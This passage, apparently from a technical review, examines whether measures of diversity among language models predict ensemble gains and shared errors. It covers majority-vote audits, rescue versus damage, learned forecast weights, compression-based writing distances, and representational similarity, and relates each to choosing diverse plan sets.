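For plans A and D, the first identity gives 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.2 and the second gives 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.1. Both identities also hold for larger sets if every term is an average over pairs.

If the mean error is fixed at e, disagreement equals 2(e − double-fault), as it does for the hospital plans, and strict diversity equals 2e − double-fault. Among sets of equal mean accuracy, the three measures therefore carry the same information, and a linear regression that includes all three cannot estimate their separate effects. Jaccard overlap and focal diversity are built from ratios, so in sets of three or more these identities do not determine them from the other measures.

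### Votes that rarely beat the best member

Kim gave 30 models 500 questions sampled from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Their accuracy ranged from 49% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for Qwen3.6 Plus. For each of the 31,900 possible sets of two, three or four models, Kim calculated the accuracy of a majority vote minus the accuracy of the best member. A second test used 29 models and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

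In every set, some member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. A perfect selector would therefore have beaten the best member in every set, though perhaps by only one question in some. The vote beat the best member in just 9.98% of the sets of three.

Of all 31,900 sets, 1.27% beat their best member, but that figure is too low because Kim counted a vote as correct only if more than half the members were right. Under that rule, a pair can never beat its better member, and a set of four gets no credit for a two-two split. When the most common answer counted as the vote, 4.5% of the sets of four beat their best member.

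The comparison also favours the best member, because Kim picked it using the same questions that decided the result. Someone choosing a model in advance does not have that advantage. When Kim used half the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote won in 18.7% of the sets of three.

Votes among more models can also fall short of the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. On questions that several models missed, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong answer.

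### How accuracy misleads in both directions

Kim then correlated each measure with the gain from voting. To control for accuracy, Kim ranked the sets on every quantity, removed the part of each ranking that the members' accuracy could predict, and correlated what was left. The table gives the results for sets of three on MMLU-Pro. The last column shows the share of each measure's variation in rank explained by the members' best and mean accuracy.

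| Measure | No control | Best member's accuracy controlled | Best and mean accuracy controlled | Variation accounted for by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.65 | −0.80 | +0.34 | 98.9% |
| Disagreement | −0.67 | −0.74 | +0.29 | 92.2% |
| Jaccard overlap | +0.54 | +0.53 | −0.23 | 56.4% |
| Focal diversity | −0.54 | −0.53 | +0.05 | 45.2% |
| Double-fault | −0.45 | −0.82 | −0.43 | 85.7% |

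Without a control for accuracy, diversity appears to hurt a vote on four of the five measures. In an invented example of how this can happen, one set has a strong member and two weak ones, all failing independently. The other has three strong members whose failures overlap, with any two failing together in 5% of cases and all three in 3%.

| | Mixed set | Strong set |
|---|---|---|
| Members' error rates | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
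| Average disagreement | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Average double-fault | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Error rate of the vote | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gain over the best member | −11 points | +1 point |

The mixed set's vote does badly because its two weak members often outvote the strong one. Disagreement and Jaccard overlap make diversity look like the cause, while double-fault makes it look like shared failure, even though the members fail independently.

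In *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark for bioengineering, the least accurate models had the most distinctive patterns of right and wrong answers, but they were of little use in a vote because they were so often wrong. A vote among the three most accurate models was no more accurate than the best model alone (90.0%), while votes among the top five or seven reached 91.1%.

Strict diversity gave almost the same information as accuracy in Kim's data. Its correlation with mean error was 0.991 on MMLU-Pro and 0.988 on TruthfulQA. Strict diversity also depends on double-fault, so the identities do not require this correlation. But double-fault mostly followed accuracy too, so strict diversity varied little independently of accuracy.

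The changes of sign do not show that diversity helps. The coefficient of +0.34 for strict diversity rests on about 1% of that measure's variation. It fell to +0.09 when Kim allowed for a nonlinear effect of accuracy, and to about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models. Focal diversity was less tied to accuracy than the other measures, but after controlling for accuracy it predicted almost nothing in sets of three and had a weak association in the opposite direction in sets of four.

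The double-fault correlation also depends on which accuracies are controlled for. Controlling only for the best member's accuracy strengthened it from −0.45 to −0.82. A low double-fault value then often just means that the other members are good. Also controlling for mean accuracy roughly halved the correlation.

### Separating useful disagreement from an accuracy gap

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, handles unequal accuracy differently, by splitting a pair's disagreement in two. Rescue is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and damage is the share that only the stronger one gets right. Damage minus rescue is exactly the gap in accuracy. Since the two add up to disagreement:

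rescue = ½ × (disagreement − accuracy gap)

Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 30% of questions. If the models are equally accurate, each can correct the other on 15% of all questions. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the weaker model can't correct any of the stronger one's errors, because the accuracy gap accounts for the full 30%.

For a pair, rescue is also the largest gain a perfect selector could achieve, so it indicates the value of a second proposer better than disagreement does.

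The ordinary correlation between two models' records doesn't show this. In the second example, the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong, yet the correlation is only 0.41, which makes the pair look fairly diverse. But 0.41 is the highest value possible for models with those accuracies, so Ali divides the correlation by its maximum, which gives 1 in this case.

Ali tested the idea on all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models, giving the weaker model 40% of the vote. The unadjusted correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in the gain from voting on any of three benchmarks. The adjusted correlation explained 67% on a large set of multiple-choice science questions, but only 18% on a smaller set and 8% on digital-forensics tasks. The forensics tasks are the closest of the three to open-ended work, because the models investigated files with software tools and answered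 in their own words. On these tasks, the accuracy gap alone explained 68% of the variation, and only 7 of the 45 pairs gained from voting.

A score that combined the adjusted correlation with the models' accuracies was more dependable. Ali set its coefficients on the large science benchmark and kept them for the other two. The score's ranking of pairs correlated with the actual gains at 0.84 on the forensics tasks and 0.51 on the smaller science benchmark, but on the smaller science benchmark its numerical predictions were slightly worse than assuming no gain. Controlling for accuracy therefore helps to screen pairs but does not predict gains precisely.

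### The signal that remained

Of Kim's five measures, only double-fault correlated with the gain from voting in a consistent direction. Among sets with similar best and mean accuracy, those with more joint failures tended to gain less, with a correlation of −0.43 on MMLU-Pro and −0.55 on TruthfulQA. The correlation stayed negative under every control Kim tried.

The size of the correlation varied much more, from about −0.18 to −0.57 across most of the checks. Because the 31,900 sets reuse the same 30 models, they are far from independent, so Kim tested the result by repeatedly drawing random groups of models. For sets of three on MMLU-Pro, the interval ran from −0.54 to −0.19. For sets of four, it ran from −0.52 to +0.05, which includes zero. Among nine models from Chinese developers, the correlation was only −0.04, although these models form just 84 sets of three.

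The association was also weakest on difficult questions. Kim used half the models to sort questions by difficulty and formed sets from the other half. The correlation was between −0.75 and −0.85 on easy questions, but only about −0.2 on hard ones. The main analysis had relatively few hard questions, because Kim kept only the 356 for which a program could read an answer from all 30 models. Average accuracy was 79% on these and 66% on the questions left out. The weak correlation on hard questions seriously limits the result's use for assembling a plan set, because people usually want several plans when a task is hard.

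The signal also doesn't reliably identify which sets will gain. Kim measured double-fault on half the questions and used it to predict which sets would gain on the other half. When comparing a set of three that gained with one that did not, the prediction ranked the gaining set higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A winning vote and a sound plan

Majority-vote gain is a strict test of diversity. In a set of three, the vote is correct only if at least two members are, and it must also be more accurate than the best member, which may not be identifiable beforehand. A plan set needs only one sound plan, provided the evaluator can find it.

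As with the patterns of success and failure, the two goals can pull in opposite directions, and for three members a short formula explains why. Let p₂ be the share of cases in which exactly two of three members fail, and p₃ the all-fail rate. The vote fails in p₂ + p₃ of the cases. A case with two failures contains one pair that fails together, and a case with three failures contains three such pairs, so the average double-fault is (p₂ + 3p₃)/3. It follows that:

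error rate of the vote = 3 × double-fault − 2 × all-fail rate

At a given level of double-fault, a higher all-fail rate makes the vote more accurate but a perfect evaluator less accurate. The vote already fails when two members fail, so a third failure in the same case does not change the result, and concentrating joint failures in a few cases means the vote fails in fewer cases overall.

Hospital plans A, C and D have an average double-fault of 0.1 and never all fail, so the formula gives a vote error of 0.3, the same as for each plan alone. Voting therefore doesn't reduce the error, but a perfect evaluator could always choose a sound plan.

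This helps to explain why Kim found that, after controlling for accuracy, the all-fail rate had a correlation of only −0.10 with the gain from voting, much weaker than double-fault. The weak correlation is no reason to ignore the all-fail rate when choosing plans, because it reflects the arithmetic of voting, and the audit did not test whether any of the five measures predicts the all-fail rate.

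Real evaluators read the candidates instead of counting votes, but having more to read does not always help them. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested one model on 200 questions that require combining facts from several sources. The model answered under four conditions, with candidate answers from either a weaker or a stronger group of models.

| What the model received | Accuracy with weaker candidates | Accuracy with stronger candidates |
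|---|---|---|
| No candidate answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One candidate, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separately produced candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With weaker candidates, the model did better when shown three separate answers than one answer repeated, but worse than when shown one answer once or none. If repetition were the only baseline, diversity would appear to add almost three points, even though the model did better on its own. A fair test of a diverse plan set should also compare it with a single plan and with the evaluator working unaided.

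### Learned weights in a crowd of forecasters

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026), a forecasting study, seems at first to show the opposite. Douven used questions from the prediction market Manifold to ask 15 models how likely various statements were to turn out true. He fitted a logistic regression on 160 earlier questions to weight the models' forecasts, then tested it on 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended.

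The Brier score measured success as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The learned combination scored 0.241, beating a simple average (0.313) and every individual model.

Douven found that the size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were from the other models' errors, and −0.08 with its rank in accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the combination uses differences between the models' errors and does not simply pick out the best forecasters.

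The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. With only fifteen models, a correlation of 0.48 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some of the improvement probably comes from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50% rather than from diversity, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than any individual model. One simple formula that Douven derived from the learned combinations uses the difference between two models' forecasts and can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, yet it scored 0.243.

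The learned combination gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance. Moving every forecast towards 50% would not change that ordering, so caution is not the whole explanation.

Two other studies support the general point. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from five models of roughly similar accuracy on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it from the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were much like each other's, lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers did not calculate confidence intervals, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

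*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo et al., 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of forecasters on a larger collection of questions. Each pair excluded the best forecaster in its group. 28.1% of the pairs matched or beat that forecaster when their forecasts were combined with learned weights, compared with 6.2% with a simple average.

These results do not conflict with Kim's audit, because Kim studied equally weighted votes, where a weak member hurts the result however unusual its errors are. A learned combination can give that member little weight, or even a negative one. The types of outcome also differ, because opposite errors in two probabilities partly cancel when averaged, while two wrong votes for different answers do not produce a right one.

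The studies also agree that diversity of errors is what matters. Douven defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, explicitly not as the spread of the forecasts, and shared error was the signal that survived in Kim's audit. The correlation of −0.08 describes how one regression distributed its weights among fifteen models. It does not show that accuracy is unimportant, or whether a group of better forecasters would do better.

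The forecasting results apply more directly to models that evaluate plans than to models that generate them, because plans cannot be averaged like probabilities and a negative weight on a plan has no clear meaning. If several models each estimated the chance that a hospital plan would work, the hospital could combine their estimates with learned weights. To learn those weights, it would need a record of earlier plans, the models' estimates for them and what happened when each plan was carried out.

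## Predicting shared wrong answers from how models write

Measuring joint failure requires graded answers, which people often don't have when they choose models to write plans. Samples of the models' ordinary writing are easier to get. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou tested whether differences in these samples predict which models will give the same wrong answers to unrelated questions.

### Open-ended writing and separate benchmarks

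The study used 38 model configurations, including two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. Each configuration answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, which gave about 190,000 responses. The prompts came from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of how similar models' open-ended answers are.

The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions, attempting each question five times. For nearly all of the 703 pairs formed by the 38 models, Tieman and Markou could compare the distance between the two models' writing with the wrong answers they shared. The distances did not depend on the benchmark answers, so using the same text twice cannot explain a correlation.

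For embedding distance, they used MiniLM, a small embedding model. For compression distance, they paired each response from one model with one of the other model's responses to the same prompt, calculated the normalised compression distance for each pair, and averaged the results. Their compressor, PPMd, predicts each byte (roughly, each character) from the bytes just before it, so two responses that follow similar patterns compress well together.

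### Shuffling the characters

Two responses can also compress well together because they use characters at similar frequencies, regardless of order. To separate this effect from that of shared words and phrases, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes within each response and measured the distance between the shuffled versions. Shuffling keeps every byte but destroys the words and phrases. They shuffled each response 20 times to average out chance variation.

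For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line that predicts a pair's original distance from its shuffled distance. The order-specific distance is the original distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the 100 prompts. If the line predicts 0.70 for a pair and the original distance is 0.76, the pair scores +0.06 on that prompt, which means its responses differ more than their characters alone would predict. A pair that scores zero is as far apart as the line predicts, so its responses can still differ.

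"Order" here means which characters tend to follow which within short stretches of text, not the order of steps in a plan. Shuffling also doesn't change a response's length, so the control may remove some effects of length as well as the effects of character frequencies.

### Counting shared wrong answers

On each question, five answers from each of two models give 25 pairings. Tieman and Markou set aside the pairings in which both answers are right and calculated the fraction of the rest in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is B. One model answers B twice and C three times, and the other answers B once, C twice and D twice. Both are right in two pairings, and both answer C in six of the other 23, so the rate is 6/23, or 0.26. For a whole benchmark, they summed each of the two counts over all questions before dividing.

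They compared this rate with the one expected by chance:

expected rate = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both models err, given that at least one does, assuming independent errors. The factor h is the probability that two wrong answers match. Tieman and Markou estimated it for each question from the other 36 models, then averaged the estimates. The corrected score is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), the same form as CAPA.

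If two models each err on 40% of questions, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.16/0.64 = 0.25 of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If two wrong answers match half the time, the expected rate of matching wrong answers on those questions is 0.125, and an observed rate of 0.30 gives a corrected score of (0.30 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) = 0.2.

The factor h accounts for tempting wrong options, which Kim and colleagues' comparison with random guessing did not. But the fraction uses each model's overall error rate, so the correction does not account for some questions being harder than others. Two models whose only similarity is that they struggle with the same hard questions will usually score above zero, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs.

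The score also combines failing together with choosing the same wrong answer, which is awkward for plan sets. In the invented example used for CAPA, the first pair never gives the same wrong answer, so its rate before the chance correction is zero. In the second pair, at least one model is wrong on 30% of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 10%, so the rate is 0.33. The first pair looks safer on this measure, even though its models fail together twice as often. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that the two components need separate tests.

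### The correlations

To control for capability, they used the same kind of rank adjustment as Donghwan Kim's audit, here for the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies. A negative correlation means that pairs whose writing differs more share fewer wrong answers. These are the averages over the ten benchmarks:

| Distance between two models' writing | Correlation with shared wrong answers |
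|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −0.019 |
| Compression distance, original text | +0.101 |
| Compression distance, shuffled text | +0.150 |
| Order-specific compression distance | −0.148 |

The interval for embedding distance includes zero. Greater unadjusted compression distance is associated with slightly more shared error, so anyone who used it to pick a varied pair of models would have tended to get a slightly worse pair. Only the part of the compression distance that depends on order has the expected association with less shared error, so the finding depends heavily on the shuffling control.

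When Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs into bands by embedding distance, the corrected score for shared wrong answers was 0.141 in the lowest band and 0.139 in the highest. When they used the order-specific distance, the score fell by about half, from 0.167 to 0.086. That distance still predicts the score poorly for most individual pairs, since a correlation of −0.148 accounts for about 2% of the variation in rank that remains after controlling for accuracy.

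The result also depends on how the analysis controls for accuracy. Adjusting only for the gap in accuracy gives an association of −0.037. Adjusting for accuracy itself instead of its rank gives −0.110 with a quadratic adjustment and −0.026, almost no association, with a linear one. Tieman and Markou argue that ranks fit the data better, which is plausible because the relationship between accuracy and shared error may not be linear.

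### Resampling models instead of pairs

Each model belongs to 37 of the 703 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. One model with an unusual style and unusual errors could create a correlation by itself. Tieman and Markou estimate that differences between individual models account for 59% of the variation in compression distance and 61% to 85% of the variation in shared error. Their variance formula implies that, for a simple average of the compression distances, the 703 pairs are equivalent to only about 30 independent pairs.

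They therefore calculated the interval for each benchmark by resampling whole models. They repeatedly drew 38 models at random, allowing repeats, rebuilt all the pairs, and recalculated the correlation. In simulations with no true association, such intervals wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, compared with the intended 5%, so they are slightly conservative.

The order-specific correlation strengthened to −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) when embedding distance was also held fixed. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. All ten estimates use the same 38 models and distances, so they are not independent.

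### Why the embedding coefficient turns positive

With the order-specific distance held fixed, the average correlation for embedding distance becomes positive, at about +0.16, and is positive on nine of the ten benchmarks. This result follows from the close relationship between the two distances, whose rank correlation is 0.789, and is not evidence that differences in meaning make models more likely to share errors.

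For two predictors, the correlation of one with an outcome while the other is held fixed is:

(r₁ − r₂s) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − s²)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and s is their correlation with each other. With r₁ = −0.019 for embeddings, r₂ = −0.148 for the order-specific distance and s = 0.789, the formula gives +0.16. Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives −0.22. These values almost exactly match the published averages, although the published analysis controls for accuracy throughout and the 0.789 was calculated without that control.

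The positive coefficient applies only to the smaller part of embedding distance that does not overlap with the order-specific distance. Pairs that differ more in meaning usually differ more in sequence too. Overall, embedding distance is unrelated to shared error in these data, so choosing models that differ in meaning would neither help nor hurt on average. Tieman and Markou also reject the conclusion that semantic diversity is harmful.

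The same arithmetic applies to the strengthening from −0.148 to −0.216, which adds little evidence to the original three correlations. Because the predictors are so closely related, a modest change in either one could move both adjusted figures, and a stronger embedding model might produce such a change. Su and colleagues found that the choice of embedding model can alter how well a distance works. Tieman and Markou tested only MiniLM, so their results are weak evidence against embeddings in general.

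### Family resemblance and stock phrases

Tieman and Markou call the order-specific distance "inferred generative-process diversity". Like the compression distance, their reasoning starts from Kolmogorov complexity. If two texts compress well together, they argue, similar processes may have generated them. They add that a compressor cannot recover the computation inside a model, and the correlation has simpler explanations.

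One possible explanation is that the distance detects which models are related. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) describes a classifier that uses compression and related text statistics, some based on comparison with shuffled text. The classifier distinguished human, GPT and Llama writing with 93% accuracy. Related models may also share training data and therefore errors. Tieman and Markou did not control for developer, architecture or model size, although Kim and colleagues had linked these to agreement on wrong answers.

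However, the evidence that models from the same family share errors is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 models. The models tended to err on the same items and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than between them.

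If relatedness explains the correlation, the distance could still help spot undisclosed relatives among models from different companies, but it would be less useful for choosing among models known to be unrelated. Repeating the analysis without same-family pairs would help show whether relatedness is the explanation.

Much of the order-specific distance could also reflect how often two models reuse the same stock phrases or formatting. In a test with artificial sequences, Tieman and Markou varied whether two texts shared exact blocks of characters and whether they shared a rule for which characters follow which. PPMd responded to both, but about twice as strongly to the exact blocks (0.250 against 0.128). Counting shared word sequences would measure this reuse with less computation, but the study did not include distinct-n or any similar measure, so it does not show whether compression is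 better than a simple word count.

The choice of compressor also needs testing. On a subset of 16 models and 15 prompts, three other compressors ranked pairs in much the same order as PPMd, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. But this comparison used the original distances, which predicted shared failures in the wrong direction, and Tieman and Markou did not repeat the failure analysis with the other compressors. Two variants of the distance formula gave −0.209 and −0.212, but both use the same PPMd compressed sizes. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

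### Grading errors that look like shared mistakes

All 67 of Chen's models appeared to fail the same 17 MATH-500 problems. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), a web page of corrected results, reports that an audit traced 16 of those failures to faulty grading and one to a truncated answer. The corrected all-fail rate on MATH-500 is zero, so Chen's finding that the rate exceeded the pairwise prediction no longer holds for that benchmark.

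Faulty answer keys do not explain every shared error. In the estimation study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines another source of false agreement, a preference for particular answer letters. Two models that both choose A on questions they can't answer will share wrong answers without sharing a misconception. Across 24 models, letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors apart from differences in overall skill. But that result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference may matter little in other groups of models.

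Eight of Tieman and Markou's ten benchmarks have fixed answer options. Preferences for certain option letters could affect the correlation between similar writing and shared wrong answers if models that write alike also guess alike, which Tieman and Markou did not test. Errors in the answer key would also affect it if models that write alike were more likely to give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong.

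### Similar representations and different answers

Models can also be compared by their representations, the numerical activations that an input produces within the network. In May 2026, researchers compared 16 language models this way, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way.

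The models' representations were more similar on problems that most models failed (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). Within a pair, they were also more similar on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906), a pattern that held for 83 of 91 pairs. Similar representations therefore did not go with similar answers. CKA fell from 0.875 before the models began to answer to 0.274 afterwards, though part of that drop may be because the models had by then written different words.

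In a further experiment, the researchers located information in the models' activations that indicated whether an answer would be right. A detector trained on one model was 66% accurate on another. Yet removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers, so what the models share has little effect on their answers. The researchers conclude that choosing models with dissimilar representations is a poor way to get independent errors, and recommend comparing the models' outputs.

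The conclusion goes further than the evidence. An ensemble designer needs to know whether pairs of models with less similar representations share fewer errors. The experiments do not show this, because they mostly compared the same pairs across different problems. The pattern also reversed in mathematics, where representations were more alike on problems that the models solved.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations can have CKA values well above zero when there are few inputs and many activations per input. Comparing CKA between groups of problems of different sizes can therefore be misleading. This does not easily explain the result for difficult problems, because the difference was even larger in four models without instruction tuning. For those models, the hard group was larger than the easy one (173 problems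 against 100), so inflation should have reduced the difference. But untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high CKA is not evidence that two models have learned the same things.

Other work supports a weaker version of the conclusion. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed simple two-layer networks mathematically and found that networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, checked similarity measures against trained models' predictions. For language models, the rank correlation between CKA and disagreement in predictions ranged from −0.01 to 0.58, so CKA was informative only in some cases.

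Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, also found little correlation between CKA and shared errors, in this case among image classifiers. How the classifiers were trained predicted shared errors better. Among models of similar accuracy, errors overlapped least when the training data or objectives differed most. One such pair, with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, reached 83.4% when combined.

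Some evidence does link networks' internal representations to their behaviour. In *Exploring new ways* (2023), networks trained to have dissimilar internal features made slightly less consistent errors, by 3 to 7 percentage points on a chance-corrected scale, and their ensembles were more accurate than ensembles of independently trained networks. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 language models. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated better in games and wrote less novel text together, even when differences in performance were controlled for. The study did not measure shared errors.

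### From pairs of models to plans

Tieman and Markou's distance compares models using 5,000 responses from each, while a plan set usually contains only one text from each proposer. The order-specific part depends on a line fitted to 703 pairs for each prompt, and the four hospital plans form only six pairs, too few for a dependable line. Half of the responses in the study were shorter than about 660 bytes, or roughly 100 words, so it is unclear how the measure would behave on long plans.

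The study also does not cover proposers that use the same model with different prompts. Tieman and Markou found that the average embedding distance between a model's repeated responses ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 across models, but they did not test whether models with more varied responses also make more varied errors. Instructing a model to write in an unfamiliar style would probably increase its order-specific distance from other models, but these observational data do not suggest that it would also change the model's assumptions.

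The distance might help someone choose between models of similar accuracy when there are no graded answers. Even that use goes beyond the evidence, because Tieman and Markou left open whether groups of models chosen for their distance perform better. A direct test would choose some pairs of models for a high order-specific distance and others for a low one, ask each pair to plan the same tasks, and run the plans in a simulator under changed conditions. The joint failure rates would show whether the link between writing differences and shared errors on benchmarks also holds for plans.
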